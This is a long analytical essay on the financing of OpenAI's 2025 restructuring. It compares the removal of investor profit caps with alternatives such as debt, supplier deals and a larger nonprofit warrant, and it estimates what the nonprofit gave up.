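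Microsoft could wait because, without a deal, it still had a cap that rose every year, a prior claim on profits and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2030, while OpenAI had a deadline from SoftBank. Microsoft agreed on favorable terms, receiving shares worth more than its old cap, access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Piedmont Exedra reported from Nadella's testimony that Microsoft's early agreements had excluded AGI but the new one did not. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

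This answers part of Mowshowitz's objection. If OpenAI could not issue ordinary shares without Microsoft's agreement, it may have had to lift Microsoft's cap in order to raise new money, even though lifting the cap brought in no money directly.

But needing Microsoft's consent to the conversion does not mean that Microsoft could veto all new shares. OpenAI needed that consent because it was proposing to convert Microsoft's own interest, and it might not have needed it to issue shares that left the interest alone. Fortune reports that the final deal lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership, but does not describe the restriction. It may have covered only certain kinds of share or certain amounts, since it had not prevented OpenAI from raising money from venture firms in 2023 or selling $6.6 billion of convertible notes in 2024.

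Even with a veto, Microsoft did not have to ask for unlimited profits. During the talks, it offered to give up some of its equity in exchange for access to technology developed after 2030, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI might therefore have kept a cap on Microsoft's shares by conceding more elsewhere. It is doubtful that this would have been better for the nonprofit, since longer rights to the technology also have drawbacks.

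The argument also covers only Microsoft. OpenAI also lifted the caps for Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's foundation, the University of Michigan and its own staff, and there is no public evidence that any of them could have blocked the issuing of new shares. Employees, unlike the early investors, had practical leverage over the company because they could leave.

### New shares beside old claims

A new shareholder would have needed to know how the new shares ranked against the old claims. If they ranked equally, a 10% stake would receive 10% of every payout from the start. That would suit the new investors but slow repayment of the old ones, including Microsoft, which had a prior claim on profits. If the new shares ranked behind the old claims, they would receive nothing until OpenAI had paid those claims in full.

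For the invented investor, who needs an average of 4.05 times the money, standing behind the old claims changes the expected multiple as follows:

- With no old claims ahead, it is 4.6.
- With old claims frozen at $275 billion, it is 4.1, so the investor still buys.
- If only Microsoft's claim from 2023 grows by 20% a year, it is 3.6.
- If every old claim grows by 20% a year, it is 2.9, about as bad as a fixed cap of ten times on the investor's own shares.

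The old caps did little harm to new investors apart from the escalator. OpenAI could have tried to freeze the old claims in exchange for an earlier payout or additional shares. The holders would have had to agree, but OpenAI would have been asking much less of them than to give up money, and conceding much less than it would by removing every limit.

### The case from a stock market listing

OpenAI has a stronger argument for treating everyone alike if it wanted to go public. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that the change was a key demand of investors and would mean an "IPO becomes possible". City AM's *Microsoft negotiations threaten to delay OpenAI's restructuring* also linked the conversion to a possible listing.

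The shares traded on an exchange must be identical, but other claims on the company can differ. Many listed companies have a separate class of stock for their founders, and the new OpenAI also has more than one class. OpenAI says that all its equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", but *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that its certificate of incorporation lets it issue about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. These statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because preferred shares like SoftBank's usually convert into common shares at a listing. Capped claims that grow every year would be harder for the public to value than a few series of preferred stock.

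OpenAI could have dealt with much of this through a holding company. The company could have held, say, 90% of OpenAI's ordinary shares on behalf of everyone with an old claim, including the nonprofit. As it collected dividends or sold shares, it would have paid the old investors until they reached their caps, then given the rest to the nonprofit. Someone who bought OpenAI shares on an exchange would have owned the same kind of shares as the holding company and would not have needed to read the old contracts. OpenAI's employees already held their interests through a separate company, Aestas.

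The holding company would have had drawbacks. Microsoft would have had to move its interest into it, and investors close to their caps would have had little reason to care about further growth, which would be especially worrying if they were employees. Public investors would also have been nervous that the holding company might sell a huge block of shares. Still, OpenAI could have listed without releasing the old investors from their caps, and it raised $122 billion in March 2026 without listing.

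### A larger warrant for the nonprofit

The last alternative gives everyone ordinary shares and compensates the nonprofit for the lost caps with a warrant that pays out only if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. This addresses the problems of unfamiliar contracts, old claims and a public listing, since warrants are common and the public can buy shares in a company that has issued them.

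Suppose the nonprofit owns 26% and, once the company is worth more than $3 trillion, receives enough new shares to raise its stake to 52%. Everyone else's combined stake falls from 74% to 48%, so each other holder's stake shrinks by about 35%. The hypothetical investor's best outcome drops from 50 times the money invested to about 32 times, and the highest acceptable valuation drops from $341 billion to about $276 billion, a far smaller fall than a fixed cap of ten times would cause. In the $15 trillion case, the nonprofit's stake would be worth $7.8 trillion instead of $3.9 trillion.

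Investors can accept this warrant more easily than a cap because they keep sharing in the gains. But at a valuation of $3 trillion, the other holders' shares suddenly lose a third of their value, so OpenAI would have done better to issue the new shares in steps. Not For Private Gain warns that a deadline may also lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, since the warrant pays only if the share price rises fast enough, whereas residual profits had no deadline.

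OpenAI adopted this form, giving the nonprofit a 26% stake and a warrant of undisclosed size, so its investors evidently did not object in principle to the nonprofit holding a warrant. The amount remains in dispute. Lovely judged in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that the nonprofit lost an enormous amount when the caps were removed and that the extra shares only slightly made up for it, though nobody outside the deal can check this without the terms.

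The nonprofit could probably have asked for somewhat more. In January 2025, press reports put its planned stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as between 9% and 19% of the company. It ended up with 26% and the warrant, and the investors stayed. But the contracts from the 2024 and 2025 rounds limited how much more it could ask for, because they already set out how much equity those investors would receive on conversion. A larger warrant would have diluted that equity later, and the investors might have demanded a lower price in return.

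### Whether anyone examined these options

No public document shows that OpenAI's board, or either attorney general, compared the conversion with higher caps, uncapped shares for new investors only, or a larger warrant. When OpenAI told California about the board's year of deliberation, it named no alternative that the board had rejected. OpenAI has said that the nonprofit's directors had independent financial advisers, but it has not published their advice.

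The attorneys general spent more than a year on their reviews, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). They may well have asked about caps in private, but their published conditions deal mostly with control, safety and oversight. In Mowshowitz's point-by-point paraphrase of California's memorandum, none of the terms restricts what investors can earn, and the only item on the fairness of the exchange is the board's own assurance.

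Musk's lawsuit might have revealed more, but his lawyers told the judge before the trial that they did not plan to examine the 2025 terms in much detail. Schizer, their expert on nonprofits, did testify that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without adequately evaluating what it received, according to Piedmont Exedra. He relied on facts that Musk's side had asked him to assume, and in an earlier deposition quoted by OpenAI he had said his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. OpenAI could answer him by publishing the advisers' comparison of the alternatives, if they made one.

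## Testing whether debt and supplier deals could have replaced equity

OpenAI's profit caps applied only to people who owned a claim on its profits, so they did not stop the company from borrowing from a bank, renting a data centre or taking chips on credit. If it could have raised enough money in these ways, it did not need to change what its investors could earn.

In July 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend $856 billion on computing, up from the $600 billion figure it gave in February, and expected to burn $278 billion in cash, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The $278 billion better indicates how much money OpenAI needs from outsiders, since its customers' payments should cover much of the computing bill.

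OpenAI and its suppliers have announced some enormous deals, but the firm commitments are much smaller.

| Deal | Headline figure | Firm commitment | Who receives equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line, October 2024 | $4 billion, with an option on $2 billion more | $4 billion, none of it borrowed at closing | Nobody |
| Nvidia letter of intent, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | None (Nvidia later invested $30 billion instead) | Nvidia |
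| AMD supply agreement, October 2025 | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Shares only as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises | OpenAI |
| Amazon investment, February 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion, with $35 billion more on conditions | Amazon |
| Nvidia guarantee in Ohio, August 2026 | $250 billion in early talks | Up to $105 billion, payable only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent | Nvidia, in the landlord |

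### Bank credit and bonds

A lender collects interest and gets the loan back. It must be paid before anyone with a share of the profits, so a cap on those profits doesn't directly affect it. But a lender also gains nothing extra if OpenAI becomes far more valuable, so it cares mostly about the risk of not being repaid.

Debt would have been attractive to the nonprofit. Once OpenAI had repaid a loan, the lender would have had no further claim, and the residual profits would still have belonged to the nonprofit.

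OpenAI arranged a $4 billion line of credit with nine banks in October 2024, while the caps were still in place. It had not borrowed anything when the deal closed, according to OpenAI's *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* (2024). It could borrow, repay and borrow again for three years without pledging any assets. CNBC reported that the interest rate was one percentage point above a standard overnight rate, which was then just over 5%, so OpenAI would have paid about 6%.

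That is a low rate for a company with large losses, but it doesn't show that banks would have lent ten times as much on the same terms. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion from investors, more than the whole credit line, and the banks were risking an average of less than $450 million each. Many of the banks were also OpenAI's customers.

Bank of America refused to lend to OpenAI until the summer of 2026, when it provided a $520 million credit line. A year earlier, its executives had doubted whether companies with such huge capital spending could sustain their business models, according to 第一财经's *美银向OpenAI提供5.2亿美元授信额度 希望在IPO中争取一席之地* (2026). The bank changed its mind partly because it hoped to help run OpenAI's stock market listing, the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 reported in *美国银行转向支持OpenAI，提供5.2亿美元信贷额度争取IPO承销资格*. Banks can earn hundreds of millions of dollars in fees from a very large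 listing, so the chance to earn those fees may have made the loan worthwhile apart from the interest.

The $520 million loan was enough to make Bank of America one of OpenAI's largest lenders, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). The loan brought OpenAI's available credit to a little over $5 billion, 钛媒体 reported. That is about 2% of the cash OpenAI expected to burn.

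Bonds could have raised more than bank loans, because a company can sell them to pension funds, insurers and other investors as well as banks. Companies that lose money sell bonds too, usually at higher interest rates. They can lower the rate by making the bonds convertible into shares, as OpenAI's notes of October 2024 were. But buyers of convertible bonds care how much the shares can rise, so a low cap would deter them too.

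### The interest on $100 billion

If OpenAI had borrowed $100 billion at the 6% rate it agreed with its banks, it would have owed $6 billion a year in interest, or $1.5 billion a quarter.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Interest would have taken 15% of the revenue and increased the loss to $12.4 billion. (The $13.5 billion loss that investors complained about also includes $2.6 billion of stock given to employees, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains. OpenAI doesn't pay that in cash, so the smaller loss is more useful here.)

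The interest would have been a heavier burden in 2025, when OpenAI decided to convert. Its revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, so $6 billion of interest would have taken 46% of it. Even without that interest, OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion that year, according to Zitron's (2026) *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which bases the figure on audited accounts.

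OpenAI had no profits from which to pay an extra $1.5 billion a quarter in interest, although that expense would not by itself have ruined a company that was losing $10.9 billion. It would have had to use shareholders' money or borrow more. If it had added all the interest to the debt, it would have owed about $134 billion after five years, or $176 billion at 12%, which may be closer to the rate lenders would have wanted for so large and risky a loan.

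Lenders often want a company's operating profit to be several times its interest bill. At three times, a $6 billion annual interest bill would require $18 billion a year in operating profit. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was losing money at a rate of almost $44 billion a year, so its annual result would have had to improve by about $62 billion.

Lenders also want a company to have equity, meaning money from shareholders that absorbs losses first. At its $300 billion valuation of spring 2025, OpenAI appeared to have plenty. It could have lost two-thirds of that value before a $100 billion debt exceeded what remained. But the valuation depended on investors' hopes of future profits. If OpenAI had become unable to pay its lenders, investors would probably have lost those hopes too, leaving the lenders little to sell.

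Banks seem to have worried about this when SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The first attempt stalled, and SoftBank reopened the talks by offering a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The guarantee would make SoftBank itself liable if the shares did not cover the loan. These shares were uncapped, and a capped interest would probably have been worse security.

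In September 2026, SoftBank borrowed $11.9 billion for two years from around 20 banks to help pay for its investment in OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). So borrowed money can reach OpenAI if a shareholder is willing to take on the debt. But this doesn't get around the cap, because a shareholder who pays interest while waiting for a return has even more reason to want a large one.

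A very large debt would also have threatened the nonprofit's control. Shareholders who receive no dividend can only wait or sell, but unpaid lenders can push a company into bankruptcy, where a court and the creditors have a large say in what happens to it.

### Borrowing against data centres

OpenAI can rent a data centre instead of paying to build one. A developer borrows the construction money, the tenant signs a long lease, and the developer repays its lenders from the rent. The lenders care about whether the tenant will keep paying and whether anyone else would want the building if it stopped, not about how much the tenant's shareholders can earn.

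In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to rent a campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years. SB Energy, which SoftBank owns, will build it and open it in phases from 2028, according to Nvidia (2026). Nvidia agreed to support financing for the first 4.25 of a planned 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, but only for the land, power supply and building shells.

Nvidia had considered doing much more. In July it was discussing a guarantee for a $250 billion loan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia limited the final guarantee to $105 billion and made it cover the value of the buildings instead of the rent. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, sets out what has to happen before Nvidia pays:

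1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
3. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays whatever shortfall remains, up to the limit.

OpenAI must then repay Nvidia, but it may be unable to repay much if it is insolvent, so Nvidia is taking a real risk. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in remarks reproduced by Jon Peddie Research that the company's guarantees for the leases of some other AI cloud companies totaled at most $3.5 billion. The Ohio guarantee is up to 30 times as large.

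By then OpenAI had removed its caps and sold shares at a valuation of $852 billion, but the project still relied on Nvidia's support. Lenders would hardly have trusted OpenAI more as a tenant if it had kept the caps and had less cash, but removing the caps had not been enough to reassure them. They had reason to worry about OpenAI's losses whether or not its shareholders' returns were capped.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the chips, which are the most expensive part of the project. Each generation of chips at the Ohio site could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to Webull, which is more than the whole guarantee. Nvidia presents repeated chip replacement as an advantage of the site, and it is one for lenders whose collateral is the buildings, but it is a danger for lenders whose collateral is the chips. SiliconANGLE reported that a system Nvidia plans to release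 in the second half of 2027 will do more than four times as many calculations per second as its current ones.

As a rough example, suppose OpenAI buys $100 billion of chips, which lose a third of their value each year, and a lender wants the debt repaid in five equal yearly instalments.

| End of year | Value of the chips | Still owed on a $100 billion loan | Still owed on a $74 billion loan |
|---|---|---|---|
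| 1 | $67 billion | $80 billion | $59 billion |
| 2 | $44 billion | $60 billion | $44 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |

If the lender had financed the whole purchase, it could not have recovered its money by selling the chips at the end of any of the first three years. The most it could safely lend is about $74 billion, and OpenAI would have to find the other $26 billion from shareholders or its own revenue. (The rate at which the chips lose value is invented, and a faster fall would mean a smaller loan.)

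Data centre finance can cover land, buildings, power equipment and part of the cost of chips, but not researchers' pay or operating losses. Rent adds to those losses once the data centre opens.

### Suppliers who lend to their customers

A supplier may lend money when a bank won't. Suppose a chipmaker spends $25 million making chips and sells them for $100 million. If it lets the buyer pay over several years, it recovers its costs once the buyer has paid $25 million. A bank that lent the same buyer $100 million would need all of it back to break even.

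In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases for OpenAI, as well as guaranteeing the Ohio loan. Nvidia did not mention such financing in its August announcement. It has since announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. But that money is meant for the industry as a whole, and the partners had not yet signed definitive agreements.

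A profit cap matters little to a bank or a supplier that lends to a company, because neither shares in the company's profits. The supplier does need the company to survive long enough to pay, and preferably to order again.

### AMD's shares

The AMD agreement of October 6, 2025, reverses the usual compute-for-equity deal. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gives its own shares to its customer, OpenAI, and gets no OpenAI shares in return.

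OpenAI (2025) announced that it had agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years and that AMD had issued it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the first shares when it deploys the first gigawatt and can earn more as its purchases grow, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs* reports that OpenAI pays one cent a share and that the final share-price target is $600.

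At $600 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. AMD expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from the deal, so the shares might offset much of what OpenAI spent on the chips. But OpenAI would have to deploy the chips first, so the warrant is more like a rebate than upfront funding. Its value would also fall if AMD's share price did.

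Of the supplier deals, AMD's best supports the view that OpenAI could have kept its profit caps. AMD had no direct reason to care about the caps, because it received no claim on OpenAI's profits. The two companies signed about three weeks before the conversion closed, and AMD probably expected the conversion. It also needed OpenAI to have enough money to buy the chips. But the warrant itself would have worked just as well if investors' profits had stayed capped.

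### Nvidia and Amazon as shareholders

Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as it built at least 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia systems. In December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said there was still no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). By late February the companies had abandoned the plan and settled on a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, $70 billion less than the maximum announced in September, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

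Amazon made a firmer promise, agreeing to pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion later. In return, OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and to develop customised models for Amazon's products. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) includes the contract for the $35 billion. GeekWire noted that Amazon has kept secret the milestone that would trigger this payment before a listing. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

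The contract also lets Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time before a listing, at the February price of about $688 a share. At the valuation OpenAI used in November 2026, shares costing $35 billion at the February price would have been worth roughly $51 billion, ignoring dilution. Amazon's commitment is therefore partly an option on OpenAI's growth, and a low cap would have made that option less valuable.

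Both companies bought ordinary uncapped equity, so their investments do not show that supplier deals could have replaced equity. They might show that OpenAI could have found equity investors who objected less to a cap.

### Why a cap matters less to a supplier

Suppose the hypothetical investor is a chipmaker. It invests $30 billion in OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation, with its return capped at six times its investment, and OpenAI spends all $30 billion on the investor's chips. If those chips cost $7.5 billion to make (a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's), the stake really costs the chipmaker only $7.5 billion.

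To earn 15% a year for ten years, the chipmaker needs to get back 4.05 times that amount, or about $30 billion. With the same four possible outcomes as before, the capped stake would return $54 billion on average, which is 1.8 times the $30 billion investment. The chipmaker would therefore accept a six-times cap, although an ordinary fund would refuse one at any valuation.

This works only if OpenAI's orders are extra business. If the chipmaker could have sold the same chips to someone else for $30 billion, its stake costs the full $30 billion. It would then need about $122 billion, so it would refuse too. In this example, the investment is worthwhile only if at least 74% of the sales would not otherwise have happened.

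OpenAI told a court in April 2025 that developers were competing for scarce computing power. A chipmaker with a queue of customers gains less from financing one of them, so suppliers may have been less willing to accept caps then than the example suggests. They might still have wanted to secure demand for later years or keep a large customer away from a rival. The Ohio guarantee gives Nvidia a site that will need new chips for two decades. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) describes this kind of financing as a strategy that helps drive demand for Nvidia's products.

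Microsoft's acceptance of low caps in return for an exclusive licence and a cloud customer is an early case of the same thing.

### What suppliers want in return

OpenAI gets this money partly by agreeing to limit its choice of chips. The Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, for the whole lease. If AMD or Google has a better chip in 2035, OpenAI will still owe rent on buildings restricted to Nvidia's systems.

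Amazon's commitment to invest its remaining $35 billion ends if the cloud partnership ends, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. OpenAI could therefore lose a large investment over a disagreement about the quality or price of a cloud service. Microsoft also kept some exclusive rights in its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI develops a product with another company and offers it through an API, which lets other software use its models, that product must run on Azure.

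OpenAI has reduced the risk of depending on any one supplier by making deals with several. But it has promised to buy from all of them, including $250 billion of services from Microsoft, and may have to pay even if its customers want less computing than it expected.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent more than $70 billion in its last fiscal year on shares of partners and customers, and that critics have called such deals circular. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, links the Ohio guarantee to concerns about artificial demand for chips. The practical risk for OpenAI is that its suppliers could run short of money when it does. If spending on AI fell sharply, Nvidia would have less money to spare and the AMD warrant would be at its lowest value just when OpenAI most needed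 help.

### How much these deals could have covered

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had about $5 billion of bank credit, Amazon's first $15 billion and Nvidia's $30 billion. Together these came to about $50 billion, or 18% of the $278 billion it expected to burn. If Amazon also paid its remaining $35 billion and AMD's shares were worth the full $96 billion, the total would be $181 billion, or 65%. These percentages are only rough, because OpenAI had received some of the money before it made the projection. The total excludes data centre loans because OpenAI's projection presumably already counts the rent as spending.

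The higher figure is very generous, because it holds only if OpenAI meets every condition, AMD's shares reach $600, and Amazon and Nvidia would have invested just as much under a cap. OpenAI had no reason to test the last assumption, since it had removed the caps months earlier.

Some of this finance was available before the conversion. The banks opened their $4 billion credit line and AMD issued its warrant while the caps were in place, and the caps did not prevent OpenAI from renting data centres. But these deals also relied on OpenAI having money from shareholders, and its most recent investors had invested on the understanding that the caps would be removed. Bank of America's loan depended more directly on the conversion, because the bank wanted a role in a listing that would have been much harder with capped interests.

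Amazon's deal would also have been difficult before October 2025 because Microsoft had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, meaning it could take on the work before OpenAI offered it to anyone else. Microsoft gave up that right in the agreement that accompanied the conversion. OpenAI might have negotiated the same concession without changing the caps, though Microsoft would have wanted something else in return.

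Borrowing and supplier deals could have made OpenAI's equity rounds smaller, and therefore easier to fill under a high or rising cap, but could not have replaced them. Even on the generous count, OpenAI would still have needed almost $100 billion from its shareholders or other investors.

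## Pricing what the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit gave up its right to OpenAI's residual profits in the conversion. Under the 2023 terms, it had a capped claim of $6.08 billion, plus everything left after OpenAI had paid all the capped claims, which totaled $275 billion. Since October 2025, it has held a warrant and ordinary shares, which initially made up 26% of the company. The shares are worth more than the old claim if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if it does extremely well.

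### The break-even point

Call the total that OpenAI ever pays out V and the total of all capped claims T, both in billions of dollars. Once V is larger than T, the nonprofit receives:

- under the old terms, 6.08 + V − T
- under the new terms, 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V = (T − 6.08) ÷ 0.74, which is about $363 billion when T is 275. Above that figure, the nonprofit would have received all of every extra dollar OpenAI paid out under the old terms, but it receives only 26 cents under the new ones.

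T was not going to stay at 275, because of the escalator. If it applied to every claim, five yearly increases of 20% would raise T to $684 billion and the break-even point to about $917 billion. After ten increases, T would be $1.7 trillion and the break-even point about $2.3 trillion. (These figures hold the nonprofit's own capped claim at $6.08 billion. Letting it grow too would lower them by less than 2%.)

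| Total payouts | Old terms, no increases | Old terms, five increases | Old terms, ten increases | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | At most $6 billion | At most $6 billion | At most $6 billion | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | At most $6 billion | At most $6 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $322 billion | At most $6 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $780 billion |
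| $15 trillion | $14.7 trillion | $14.3 trillion | $13.3 trillion | $3.9 trillion |

The nonprofit loses the most if OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale soon. A $3 trillion payout would cost it almost $2 trillion before any increases in the profit cap, but about $520 billion after ten increases.

How long the old terms stayed better for the nonprofit depended on how fast OpenAI's value grew compared with the caps. At the conversion, investors valued the company at $500 billion, above the break-even point of $363 billion. But that point was due to rise by about 20% a year. If OpenAI's value had grown by 15% a year, it would have fallen below the break-even point after about seven years, or after three and a half years at 10% growth. To match that 20% growth for twenty years, OpenAI would have had to reach a value of about $19 trillion.

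The escalator OpenAI agreed to in 2023 was already reducing the nonprofit's residual profits before anyone proposed abolishing the caps, so the conversion did not cause that part of the nonprofit's loss.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that OpenAI pays out everything at once, and it leaves out the warrant, dilution from later share sales and the time value of money. Discounting future payments makes the loss smaller in today's dollars but doesn't change the break-even point if the money arrives on the same date under both sets of terms.

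The formula also leaves out the investors of October 2024 and March 2025, and this matters more. OpenAI had promised them uncapped shares. At the valuations they agreed to, their money would have bought about 17% of the company. If they had kept such shares while everyone else stayed under the old contracts, only 83% of the payouts would have gone to the capped claims and the residual profits. That would raise the break-even points by about 30%, to $472 billion with no increases, $1.2 trillion after five and $3 trillion after ten.

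On that basis, the exchange looks roughly fair at the October 2025 price. If OpenAI had paid out exactly $500 billion that month, the nonprofit would have received $146 billion under the old terms, or $91 billion if the first 20% increase had already taken effect. Its new shares were worth $130 billion.

The nonprofit's deal looks much worse a year later. At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, its diluted stake of about 22% was worth about $275 billion. The old terms would have given it between $490 billion and $610 billion, depending on whether two increases had taken effect, even after allowing for the new investors' shares. The $275 billion estimate fits the trial testimony in May that the stake was approaching $200 billion, which Luciano-Adams reported when the company's valuation was $852 billion.

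That comparison assumes investors would have paid just as much for new shares if earlier holders had kept their caps, which OpenAI would dispute. A valuation also reflects only investors' expectations, and OpenAI was struggling to find enough buyers at that price.

### The warrant

OpenAI has disclosed little about the warrant beyond the condition that the share price must rise more than tenfold in 15 years. The warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price. The nonprofit receives more shares the further the share price is above that level when the warrant expires.

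OpenAI has not published the warrant's number of shares or its formula. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the omission conspicuous, and the critics at Not For Private Gain list the warrant as having an "unspecified value". PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the number was still undisclosed by mid-2026, so investors could not calculate how much the warrant might dilute them. OpenAI's registration papers for a stock market listing would normally include such terms, but it submitted them confidentially, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (June 2026).

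(OpenAI had argued that investors wanted equity that was easy to understand. They nevertheless put in $122 billion while a large shareholder held a claim of unknown size on the company's future shares, though the biggest of them may have seen the terms in private.)

A tenfold rise in 15 years is growth of 16.6% a year. For a company that started at $500 billion, that means a value of $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI keeps issuing new shares, because the test is the share price, not the company's total value. The share price had roughly doubled by November 2026, so it now needs to grow by about 12% a year.

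The warrant starts to pay at around $5 trillion, which is close to where the nonprofit would need help if OpenAI takes the full 15 years. By then the escalator could have raised the old caps to about $4.2 trillion and the break-even point in the simple formula to $5.7 trillion. Below the break-even point, the nonprofit is better off with its 26% than it would have been under the old caps. The match may be a coincidence, but it counts in favour of the design.

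The warrant makes up for much less of what the nonprofit gave up if OpenAI succeeds early. Suppose the company pays out $5 trillion after five years. The nonprofit would have received $4.3 trillion under the old terms but would now receive $1.3 trillion from its shares. The warrant would still have ten years to run, and its value would depend on the share price in 2040. Large dividends would tend to lower that price. Many warrants adjust for dividends, but OpenAI has not said whether this one does.

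Lovely's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* quotes a report by The Information that the nonprofit could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reaches a valuation of $5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, under which the nonprofit should receive very little if the share price is only just above the threshold. Perhaps the source was imprecise.

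The nonprofit's tax filing for 2025 is more useful. It includes $26.8 billion of share rights, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists separately from the equity. These rights are presumably the warrant, since the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) says that the combined total includes warrants.

We can work backwards from the $26.8 billion using the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price a right to buy shares later. The answer depends on how much the share price is likely to move around. (Both rows below assume an interest rate of 4%.)

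| Assumed volatility of the share price | Value of the right to buy one share at ten times today's price | Shares the warrant would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 60% a year | 51% of today's price | About 10% of the company |
| 40% a year | 21% of today's price | About 24% of the company |

If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion when the warrant expires, a warrant of this size would bring the nonprofit roughly $500 billion to $1.2 trillion. Under the old terms, even after fifteen increases in the caps, the nonprofit would have received about $3.2 trillion more than its 26% stake would bring. The warrant would therefore cover between a sixth and two-fifths of the difference. This is a rough guess, because the nonprofit may have valued the warrant quite differently.

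### Why estimates of the loss differ so much

Nobody knows what V will be, so anyone pricing the residual profits has to guess how likely OpenAI is to succeed enormously. The hypothetical investor gives V a 50% chance of being zero, a 30% chance of being $600 billion, a 15% chance of being $3 trillion and a 5% chance of being $15 trillion. Under these odds, the $15 trillion outcome accounts for more than half of V's expected value.

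If every cap grows for the ten years before the payout, the nonprofit can expect about $861 billion under the old terms (0.15 × 1,303 + 0.05 × 13,303) and $359 billion under the new ones (0.26 × 1,380). The difference is $502 billion in ten years' time, or $124 billion today at 15% a year. The other figures in this table come from the same calculation with different assumptions:

| Loss to the nonprofit in today's money | Caps stay at $275 billion | Caps grow for ten years |
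|---|---|---|
| With the $15 trillion outcome | $219 billion | $124 billion |
| If OpenAI is worth nothing in that case instead | $85 billion | $8 billion |

If the caps grow, almost all of the nonprofit's loss comes from the one-in-twenty chance that OpenAI becomes a $15 trillion company. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach very different verdicts on the conversion if one of them considers that outcome unrealistic.

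Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion and thought it could plausibly exceed $500 billion. He started from Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion, which was very close to the figure that later came out at the trial. He argued that OpenAI was still a bet on extreme success, so most of its potential earnings lay in profits above $1 trillion. He left the full calculation to others.

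His figures are too high for a company worth $500 billion. To lose $250 billion and still have $130 billion, the nonprofit would have had to own 76% of OpenAI's value beforehand, leaving $120 billion for everyone else. Microsoft's new shares alone were worth more than that. (Mowshowitz at first believed that the $500 billion excluded the nonprofit's interest, and later corrected this.)

But he was also thinking of reports that OpenAI might go public at $1 trillion. At that value, the simple formula gives a loss of $471 billion with no increases in the caps, which is well within his range, but only $62 billion after five increases. His estimate is reasonable for someone who expected OpenAI to be worth $1 trillion soon, and the company passed that value in about a year.

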